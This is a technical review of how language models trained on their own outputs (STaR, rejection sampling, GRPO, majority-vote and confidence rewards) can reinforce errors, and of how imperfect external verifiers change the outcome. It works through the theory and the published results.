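# External Checks and Error Reinforcement When Language Models Train on Their Own Outputs

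## How a model trains on its own answers, and what a filter does

Self-training improves a machine-learning model using examples that the model itself produced. For a language model, a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, self-training usually runs in rounds. The model writes answers to a large set of problems, a filter selects or scores them, and a training step makes the selected answers more probable. The next round starts from the changed model. This avoids the cost of having people write worked solutions by hand, but a wrong answer that gets past the filter becomes a training example and makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

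Much therefore depends on the filter, or verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output during training. An external check relies on something outside the model being trained, such as a known answer, a test suite for a program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. An internal signal comes from the model's own outputs, such as how many of its attempts agree or its confidence in what it wrote. External checks may reduce self-reinforcing error, but they also make mistakes, so it is an open question how much of the bias they remove and how much they shift to cases the check does not cover.

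### Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling

This problem first appeared in image classification. In pseudo-labelling, a network trained on a few labelled images predicts labels for a large unlabelled collection, then trains on those predictions as if they were true. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term confirmation bias to describe how the network overfits to its own incorrect labels, grows more confident in them, and then becomes harder to correct. They measured the network's average certainty on the images it misclassified in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that this certainty rose sharply during training.

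With only 500 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling had a validation error of 52.44%. Mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the error to 32.10%. Including at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100 reduced it to 35.08% without mixup and 13.68% with it. Mixup only tempers the network's confidence, while the true labels add information that the network did not already have, as external checks do in the loops below. With 4,000 labels, the error was much lower to begin with, and the two methods together reduced it from 11.40% to 6.90%.

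### STaR: keep what reaches the known answer

A language model's output is a passage of reasoning that ends in an answer, so it can go wrong in more ways than a class label can. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential method for training a model on its own reasoning. It starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions, and about ten examples of written-out reasoning, called rationales.

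1. With the example rationales in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. The filter keeps a rationale if its answer equals the known one and drops it otherwise.
3. For each question it failed, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If it now reaches that answer, the new rationale joins the training set without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided.
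4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rationales from both passes. They start each time from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The hint is included because a problem the model never solves contributes no training signal, so without hints, progress ends once the model stops solving new problems. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% with the full procedure and 68.8% without the hints. The same model trained to give answers directly scored 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model about thirty times larger scored 73.0%.

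The filter checks only the final answer, not the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't. But a random guess on a five-choice question is right 20% of the time whatever the reasoning, and crude word-similarity heuristics reach about 30%. They warn that tasks where guesses often succeed, such as yes/no decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they call filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks an open problem. Some of the rationales that passed the filter did little more than restate the condition in the question and assert that the chosen option met it.

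They also tried a simpler way to get more data, sampling at a higher temperature (with more randomness), but this made things worse. The model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic its written working gradually became meaningless and it stopped improving. So the loop could train a model on nonsense even when the answer key was perfectly accurate.

### Rejection sampling, RLVR and GRPO

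Most later methods keep this loop and change two things: which model the samples come from, and what happens to the rejected ones.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the plainest variant. In the notation of Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, a model $T$ writes $K$ solutions $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to a problem $x$, and training uses only the subset

$$\mathcal{Y}^+(x)=\{\,y_k : \mathrm{corr}(y_k)=1\,\},$$

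where $\mathrm{corr}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct. The model $T$ can be a separate teacher. When it is the model in training, the procedure is STaR with several attempts per problem and no hints.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets these methods side by side by writing them all as one update. For a question $q$ and an output $o$, the parameters $\theta$ move along

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} c(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right],$$

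where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token. The gradient term is the direction that makes the output more probable, and the coefficient $c$ sets how far to move along it. In rejection sampling $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the samples come from the model as it stood before this training began. An online version has the same coefficients but draws fresh samples from the current model. In both, a rejected answer has no effect at all.

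GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, lets the coefficient go negative. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and scores each against the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This score $A_i$, the advantage, applies to every token of answer $i$. Suppose the group has eight answers and the reward is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. If the filter accepts four, the accepted answers get +1 and the others −1. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. A single accepted answer on a hard problem is therefore reinforced most strongly, which helps if the answer is right but does harm if the filter accepted it by mistake. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

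The original GRPO took its rewards from a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that model with an automatic check. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier error in *Checking the Checkers*. They credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the use of GRPO with such checks, and report that this combination now underpins most open reasoning models. They also point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, because the analysis showing that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any yes-or-no reward.

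The update rule determines which of the filter's mistakes do harm. Rejection sampling only loses a training example when it discards a correct solution, whereas GRPO trains the model away from that solution if it receives a reward of zero. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, found this difference in code generation. Under rejection sampling, wrongly accepted programs lowered later accuracy, while wrongly rejected ones did almost no harm. Under GRPO, the wrongly rejected programs produced the larger gradient, which pushed the model away from working code.

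### Replacing the answer key with a vote or a confidence score

Every loop so far needs known answers or tests. Zelikman and colleagues already suggested a way around this in 2022: take the most frequent answer among several samples and treat it as the truth. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a reinforcement learning method on that idea (the letters stand for test-time reinforcement learning). If $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the final answers of $N$ samples, the majority-vote reward is

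$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a].$$

In the main experiments, the model writes 64 answers to each problem for the vote, and 32 of these are used for training. The rest of the method is ordinary GRPO. Training on majority-vote labels differs from training on true answers only in the source of the label, so the two can be compared quite directly.

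In another example with eight samples, four give the answer 12, two give 15, one gives 9 and one gives 20. The correct answer is 15. With an answer key, the two correct samples would have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. With the vote, the four samples that say 12 get +1 and the rest get −1, so the vote accepts four wrong samples and rejects both correct ones. The update then makes 12 more common, so the next vote is likely to choose 12 by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle as the characteristic failure of unverified consensus. It is the same confirmation bias that Arazo described, except that the wrong label comes from a vote instead of a class prediction.

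How much this matters depends on how varied a model's wrong answers are. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer on complex reasoning tasks is not always correct and can reflect a systematic bias. When Deng and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, its wrong answers generally became more varied as problems got harder. This helps majority voting, because scattered errors seldom outnumber a correct answer. But on some problems the model failed nearly every time and gave almost the same wrong answer each time, which extra votes cannot correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still lists the lack of a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable as an obstacle to designing these methods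 well.

Confidence rewards go further and drop the comparison of answers. A common choice is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$ over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens, averaged over the answer:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

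Self-certainty is zero when every next token is equally likely and grows as probability concentrates on a few tokens. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as its only reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list several related rewards, such as low entropy at each token or high probability for the whole answer. All of these reward concentrated predictions, an idea the paper traces back to entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling in classifiers.

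When the reward is the model's own confidence, GRPO gives a positive advantage to any answer with more than the group's average confidence, whether or not the answer is true. No step accepts or rejects answers, so the method relies on confidence and correctness going together often enough. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) starts from the question of whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting improvement, and proposes using the signal selectively so that the gains hold up during training.

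### How many of the accepted answers are wrong

A filter that accepts or rejects each output can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong output that the filter accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that the filter accepts. The true positive rate $\tau$ is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

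Neither rate gives the thing that matters most for the next round, which is the make-up of the accepted set. For that one also needs the share $p$ of the model's outputs that are correct to begin with. A randomly chosen output is correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, is

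$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) applies the same quantities to choosing among answers at the time of use. The filter's precision is one minus its false discovery rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) observes that if one keeps resampling until the filter accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right converges to the filter's precision, so more resampling alone cannot raise the chance above that level.

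Most people would call a filter good if it accepted 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows the results of applying such a filter to 1,000 samples from models (or problem sets) with different success rates.

| Correct before filtering | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 30% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
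| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

Every row uses the same filter, which divides the ratio of wrong to right answers by $\tau/f$, here 19, whatever the ratio was at the start. At a 30% success rate, most of the model's answers are wrong, but most of those the filter accepts are right. At 2%, the model produces 49 wrong answers for each right one, and filtering still leaves nearly three wrong answers in the training data for each right one. Below a success rate of 5%, most of what this filter accepts is wrong.

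This helps the loop as long as the model improves on a fixed set of problems, because $p$ rises and a larger share of the accepted solutions is correct. But developers who want further progress move on to harder problems, or sample more often to get at least one accepted solution to each problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of the extra sampling, assuming for simplicity that the filter accepts every correct solution and that $f$ is the same for all problems. A problem that yields its first accepted solution only on attempt $N$ has an observed pass rate of $1/N$, and a low pass rate is evidence that the model can't solve the problem. With $f$ at 5%, the paper's point estimate of the chance that the accepted solution is wrong is about 5% when it took two attempts, 16% when it took four, and 79% when it took sixteen. From twenty attempts on, the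 estimate is 100%, since false positives alone would explain the pass rate.

The assumption that $f$ is constant is doubtful, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, because a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck than an open one. The direction of the effect still seems solid. When human experts re-marked accepted solutions for them, the share of solutions that were wrong rose from 28% on the easiest group of problems to 49% on the hardest.

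### Wrong answers, wrong reasoning, missing problems

So far, "wrong" has had two meanings. A filter may accept an incorrect final answer because the answer key has an error or the tests are too weak, or it may accept a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that whether the second case counts as a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward. The same answer check can therefore have almost no errors if the aim is a correct answer and a great many if the aim is sound reasoning.

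The false discovery rate quantifies Zelikman's warning about guessable tasks. Suppose 30% of a model's rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, and the rest amount to random guesses. On a five-choice question, $f$ is 20% and about 32% of the accepted rationales are unsound. On a yes/no question, $f$ is 50% and about 54% are unsound. When the answer is a number with a thousand equally plausible values, only about 0.2% are unsound. Open-ended problems do worse than this in practice because real reasoning errors are not random guesses, and a solution can skip a case or make two mistakes that cancel and still reach the right number.

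STaR's hints put the correct answer in the prompt, so reaching that answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are good. Rao and colleagues also show the model the true answer when it repairs failed solutions, so they add a further test. They remove the final answer from the repaired solution and keep the solution only if the model, given the remaining steps but not the true answer, reaches the answer again.

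A filter also changes which problems the model trains on, even if every verdict is correct. Rejection sampling drops each problem for which no sample passed, which removes the hardest problems. GRPO gives the model no training signal from those problems either, or from problems where every sample passed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the final STaR model trained on solutions to 28.7% of the available questions, including those solved with hints.

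## Theory of loops that trust the model's own agreement

He et al. proved a theorem about where training on a single problem ends up under the self-reinforcing cycle of majority voting. Several papers from 2026 have since tested and relaxed the theorem's assumptions.

### The sharpening theorem

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, multiplied by a strength $\beta$:

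$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

For a fixed reward, this problem has a well-known exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Because the majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, a full update multiplies the weight of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. If the majority answer had probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, then

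$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This formula does not depend on the true answer. If each round uses the previous round's updated model as its reference and the same answer keeps winning the vote, that answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$ after $k$ rounds. Therefore $p$ converges to 1 whether the initial majority was right or wrong.

Suppose 40% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and the rest are scattered among other answers. With $\beta\approx1.44$, each full update doubles the odds of the majority answer.

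| Round | Odds of the wrong answer | Share of the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.33 | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 10.67 | 91% | 4% |

If the 40% answer had been correct, the same arithmetic would have raised the model's accuracy on this problem from 40% to 91%. But a majority vote over the untrained model's samples would already have picked that answer. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, proves more generally that an idealised update on one problem leaves the most probable answer unchanged. Training makes a single sample do about as well as a majority vote did before.

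### What the assumptions hide

The compounding in the table depends on updating the reference model each round. Many implementations instead keep the reference fixed at the initial model, and *SIMIT* shows that this limits how far the correct answer falls. The second round then solves the same optimisation problem as the first, so the wrong answer stays at 57% and the correct one at 21%.

In practice this protection is weak, because the penalties are small or absent. He and colleagues used no KL penalty by default, and adding one with $\beta=0.005$ barely delayed the collapse. At that strength the formula multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{200}$ in a single full update, so almost all the probability would end up on that answer even with a fixed reference.

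The drift does not need a penalty term at all. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, computes the average update for a problem with two possible answers and a vote among three samples. A sample with the first answer, which has probability $p$, wins the vote unless both other samples disagree, so it earns the reward with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A sample with the second answer earns it with probability $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the average push on the log-odds of the first answer is proportional to

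$$F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive above one half and negative below it. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the same for GRPO with any odd number of samples (three or more). An even split is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and a correct answer that starts with a probability below one half keeps losing probability.

Real training takes small gradient steps, not full updates. The theorem allows for this by assuming that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full update, and this assumption gives the geometric rate of convergence. In Ding's formula, the push weakens as $p$ approaches 1, so plain gradient steps would still approach certainty, but more slowly than at a geometric rate.

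A more serious assumption is that the same answer wins every vote. He et al. argue that this holds with enough samples, and they checked it on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, never changed, and reached about 99% or more within 50 steps. But their ordinary runs used only eight samples per vote, and with eight samples the 30% answer in the example above gets more votes than the 40% answer about 29% of the time.

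*SIMIT* gives an upper bound on the chance that such accidents ever change the most probable answer, again with a fixed reference. With $K$ possible answers, $T$ rounds, $N$ samples per round and an initial lead of $\delta$, the bound is $T(K-1)e^{-N\delta^2/2}$. It is most useful when the initial lead is large. For three answers, ten rounds and 64 samples per round, the bound is below 1% if the lead is 50 percentage points. If the lead is 10 points, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

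### From votes to confidence

He and colleagues extend the argument to rewards based on confidence and entropy by writing them all in one form:

$$r(x,y)=\psi\Big(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}H(q^i,\pi_\theta^i)\Big).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between an anchor distribution $q$ and the model's distribution $\pi_\theta$, the sum runs over tokens or over whole answers, $\psi$ is an increasing function, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With $\sigma=-1$ and a sharply peaked anchor, the reward is high when the model already assigns the output high probability. If a more probable solution receives $\Delta$ more reward than a less probable one, a full update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The reward gap then persists or widens, so the next update favours the same solution again.

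When the reward is the average log-probability of a solution's tokens, one full update raises the ratio of the probabilities of two solutions of the same length $|y|$ to the power $1+1/(\beta|y|)$. The more probable solution becomes even more probable relative to the other, and the larger the ratio was before the update, the larger the factor by which it grows.

The paper only sketches a proof of this extension, and the result is weaker than the theorem for votes. It assumes that more probable outputs earn more reward, which is not always true. Averaging over tokens can give a long solution a higher score than a shorter one that is more probable overall. Token-level entropy depends on how peaked the model's predictions were at each position, regardless of which token it chose, so two solutions that differ only in their last token get the same reward even if one is more probable. The paper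 notes a similar problem for self-certainty, the confidence measure behind Intuitor, and leaves it for separate analysis.

Even where the sketch holds, a confidence reward concentrates probability on particular passages of text, whereas a vote adds up all the passages that reach the same answer. Under a confidence reward, a wrong answer that the model always derives in the same words could therefore beat a more common correct answer that it derives in many ways.

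### The race between close answers

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up overtakes the leader. They study questions with a fixed list of one-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice test. Each answer has a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. Let $\zeta_0$ be the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers, and $\eta$ the effective size of a training step. If each answer has its own independent score and the steps are small,

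$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx P\big(\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}\,Y>\zeta_0\big),$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal random variable and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes.

Most of $\bar\sigma$ comes from early noise. A few lucky votes at the start shift the gap while it is still small, and every later round widens it. Later luck matters little because one answer is already far ahead. In a simulated ten-option question with eight samples per vote and $\eta=0.02$, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time, matching the formula. In 90% of the runs, the last change of leader came long before the model was nearly certain of an answer. With the same initial gap and a step a quarter as large, the formula gives the runner-up about a 15% chance of winning.

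This randomness does not favour correct answers. It sometimes replaces a wrong leading answer with a correct runner-up, and sometimes replaces a correct leading answer with a wrong one. For one model in the experiments, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was correct on 113 of the 500 chosen questions.

In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so their scores are not independent. A matrix called the kernel records how much an update to one answer's score also moves the others. As the trailing answers lose votes, their falling scores can pull one leader down more than the other. The tipping point between the two leaders then no longer lies at equal scores, and a runner-up can be the more likely winner. Smaller steps reduce the noise but leave this shift the same size. With very small steps, the winner is therefore nearly certain, but it may not be the initial majority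 answer, even with unlimited samples.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 questions per model and training only small add-on matrices (LoRA). Before training, they measured each question's kernel and used it to simulate the race. The squared error of these forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A version that ignored the interaction between answers did badly, and fitted the results only with assumed steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones. The forecasts ranked questions well, but their probabilities were too extreme for some models and not extreme enough for another. The experiments did not include long free-form answers, where the number of possible outputs is vast.

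### Three regimes of exploration

Developers often try to stop the collapse by adding exploration, meaning any term that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong such a term must be. Their basic model has one problem, $n$ possible answers and no sampling noise. The reward for an answer is the probability $p_i$ that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving every answer equal probability. The score of answer $i$ then changes at the rate

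$$z_i'=p_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big).$$

Suppose all answers are almost equally likely and one has a tiny lead $\delta$. The agreement reward pushes its score up at a rate of about $\delta/n$, and exploration pushes it down at $c\delta$. The lead therefore grows if $c<1/n$. A state in which one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally is in balance when $c=\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$, which is never more than $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$. These two values separate three regimes, shown here for ten answers:

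| Strength of exploration | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The model commits to the answer that was most probable at the start |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | The outcome depends on the starting probabilities |
| Above 0.28 | All answers become equally likely |

In the middle regime, preventing collapse takes the least strength early on. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the others share the rest equally, a strength of 0.18 is enough, but if it starts at 40%, the strength must be 0.27. The boundaries also depend on the reward. For majority votes among 16 samples, the corresponding values are 0.36 and 0.77.

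None of this corrects a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. It affects whether and how firmly the model commits to an answer, but not which answer is most probable. Changing that requires information that distinguishes the answers, such as a verifier's verdict.

Exploration can still keep the model sampling a correct minority answer. One common method adds a bonus for rare answers, equal to $-c_b\log(N_a/G)$ when $N_a$ of the $G$ samples give answer $a$. Near collapse, a mixed group typically has $G-1$ samples of the leading answer and one of another. The leading answer gets 1 more in reward, while the other gets $c_b\log(G-1)$ more in bonus, so the bonus prevents collapse only if $c_b>1/\log(G-1)$. For groups of eight, this threshold is 0.514.

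An experiment tested this on 128 competition mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial top answer was wrong on half of them. The bonus was added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $c_b=0.6$, at most 2% of the problems counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, compared with 66–79% without a bonus. The chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct (pass@32) was 71% with the bonus and 56% without it, but single-sample accuracy was lower with the bonus, at 37% against 48%. When the same bonus was added after the division, most of the problems collapsed, because the threshold there is two to three times higher.

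### Problems that share parameters

These results describe the direction of drift on one problem. A real model trains on many problems with the same parameters, and some failures appear only then. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could win every majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. One-problem theory instead predicts that the model should settle, on each problem, on one of that problem's own leading answers.

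Ding models how such a collapse could happen. Each of $N$ two-answer problems has a score

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a parameter that moves all problems towards the same answer, such as a general preference for one number. With more problems, each $u_i$ receives a smaller share of the training signal, while $v$ collects the signal from all of them. As long as the model is undecided on most problems, voting amplifies any small shift in $v$. A larger training set slows the individual problems down and gives this shift more time to grow.

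In one set of simulations, the initial majority answer was correct on 80% of the problems, and the critical training set size was about 536 problems. Below that size, each problem settled on its own majority answer and accuracy stayed near its starting level. When there were more problems, they all ended on the same answer, so the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. This matches the finding by He and colleagues that voting was stable on small training sets and collapsed on large ones.

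Ding also trained small networks to compare two sums of digits. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented the collapse, and adding it back restored the collapse. Predictions made from the initial network ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but they underestimated how often the runs collapsed and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

The multiple-choice experiments show a milder form of the same influence. When Hwang and colleagues trained sets of 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with a predicted 83% for the same questions trained separately. Shared parameters can also help. In Ding's model, if raising the network's confidence on one problem also raises its confidence in its existing answers to the others, the problems are harder to pull to a common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026)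 adds that an update sums the gradients of many different problems, so errors in their votes can partly cancel.

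## Theory of loops that trust an imperfect outside check

A majority vote rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. An outside check favours correct answers as long as it accepts them more often than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for GRPO. Like the sharpening theorem, its model covers one problem at a time, and it describes the average effect of small training steps.

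### The J threshold

Let $w$ be the probability that the model answers the problem wrongly. As before, the check accepts a share $\tau$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The average reward is then

$$q=\tau(1-w)+fw=\tau-Jw,\qquad J=\tau-f.$$

The difference $J$ is Youden's index, a measure from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

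GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, a correct answer therefore has an average advantage of $(\tau-q)/\sigma=Jw/\sigma$, and a wrong one has $(f-q)/\sigma=-J(1-w)/\sigma$. The gap between them is $J/\sigma$. Averaged over samples, a step of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds of a wrong answer by $-\eta\,w(1-w)J/\sigma$. A small change in the log-odds changes $w$ itself by $w(1-w)$ times as much, so

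$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive when $w$ is between 0 and 1. Wrong answers therefore die out if $J>0$ and take over if $J<0$, while $w$ does not change on average if $J=0$. A less accurate check with positive $J$ slows the process but does not change the end point, which is what the paper's title refers to. With $J=0.5$, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check.

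This threshold does not depend on how hard the problem is. The filter in the earlier table, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, has $J=0.9$ even at a 2% success rate, where 72% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Rejection sampling moves the success rate in the same direction, because a mostly wrong training set can still improve the model if it is less wrong than the model's own output. If the model reproduces the accepted set exactly in each round, the odds of a correct answer grow 19-fold per round, and the success rate rises from 2% to 28%, 88% and 99% over three rounds.

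The claim about the end point needs one qualification. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards a fixed reference model, training stops where the penalty balances the reward:

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}-\log\frac{w_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-w_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w(1-w).$$

Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time and $\eta/\beta=10$. With a perfect check, training settles at about 7% wrong answers. With a check that accepts 65% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones, it settles at about 25%, and further training does not close the gap.

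No check can improve a model that never produces a correct answer, because then $w=1$ and the drift is zero for every value of $J$. When correct answers are rare, learning is slow and erratic. A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces a correct answer in about 8% of its groups of eight, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so in under 1% of them. The remaining groups produce no update if the check is perfect, but false positives cause some of them to reinforce a wrong answer.

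### The code experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated each problem's test-suite verdict as ground truth and flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. Training used groups of eight samples and no KL penalty, with five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

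| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the sign of $J$ throughout. According to the paper, the runs were too short to test whether noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy.

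The simple model fits the run at $J=-0.1$ less well. It predicts a slow decline, with an initial drift about a third as large as in the run that accepted 70% of wrong programs and gained 1.8 points, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. These received no reward even if they were correct, which would have lowered $J$ further.

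The two runs with $J=0.3$ also differ, and accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The standard deviation $\sigma$ explains this better than the late-training result the paper connects it to. That result, in which the error shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the check never rejects a correct answer and as $1/t$ if it sometimes does, favours the run that did worse. At 12.8% accuracy, the check that wrongly rejects accepts only 4% of samples, so $\sigma$ is small and the rare accepted answer gets a large advantage. By the formula, training with this check starts out 2.3 times as fast as with the other, or about 1.25 times as fast with groups of only eight samples. Once most answers are correct, the other check is faster.

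### When one wrong answer always passes

The derivation uses a single $f$ for all wrong answers, an assumption the paper calls block symmetry. In a real check, some wrong answers pass more easily than others. If wrong answer $m$ passes with probability $f_m$ and makes up a share $s_m$ of the wrong answers, then

$$f=\sum_m s_m f_m.$$

During training, wrong answers that often pass the check become more common relative to those that seldom pass, so $f$ rises and $J$ falls even though the check itself has not changed. The equation still gives the direction at each moment, but the initial value of $J$ no longer determines where training ends. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that $f$ rose to nearly 1 during training with systematic errors of this kind.

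In the extreme case, a wrong answer and a correct answer both always pass the check. Rad and colleagues do not analyse this case, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a comparable theory for errors that a language model can exploit as the largest gap in the field. The following is therefore an inference from the theoretical model. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so the wrong answer behaves exactly like a second correct answer. When there are several correct answers, the one that was most probable at the start is known to come to dominate under GRPO.

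Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reason for ordinary policy-gradient training. The log-ratio of two answers with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and the same advantage $A$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{a}{b}=(a-b)A.$$

The model samples the more common answer more often, so that answer receives more of the total reinforcement. As long as the check still rejects other answers, $A$ is positive and the more common answer's lead grows.

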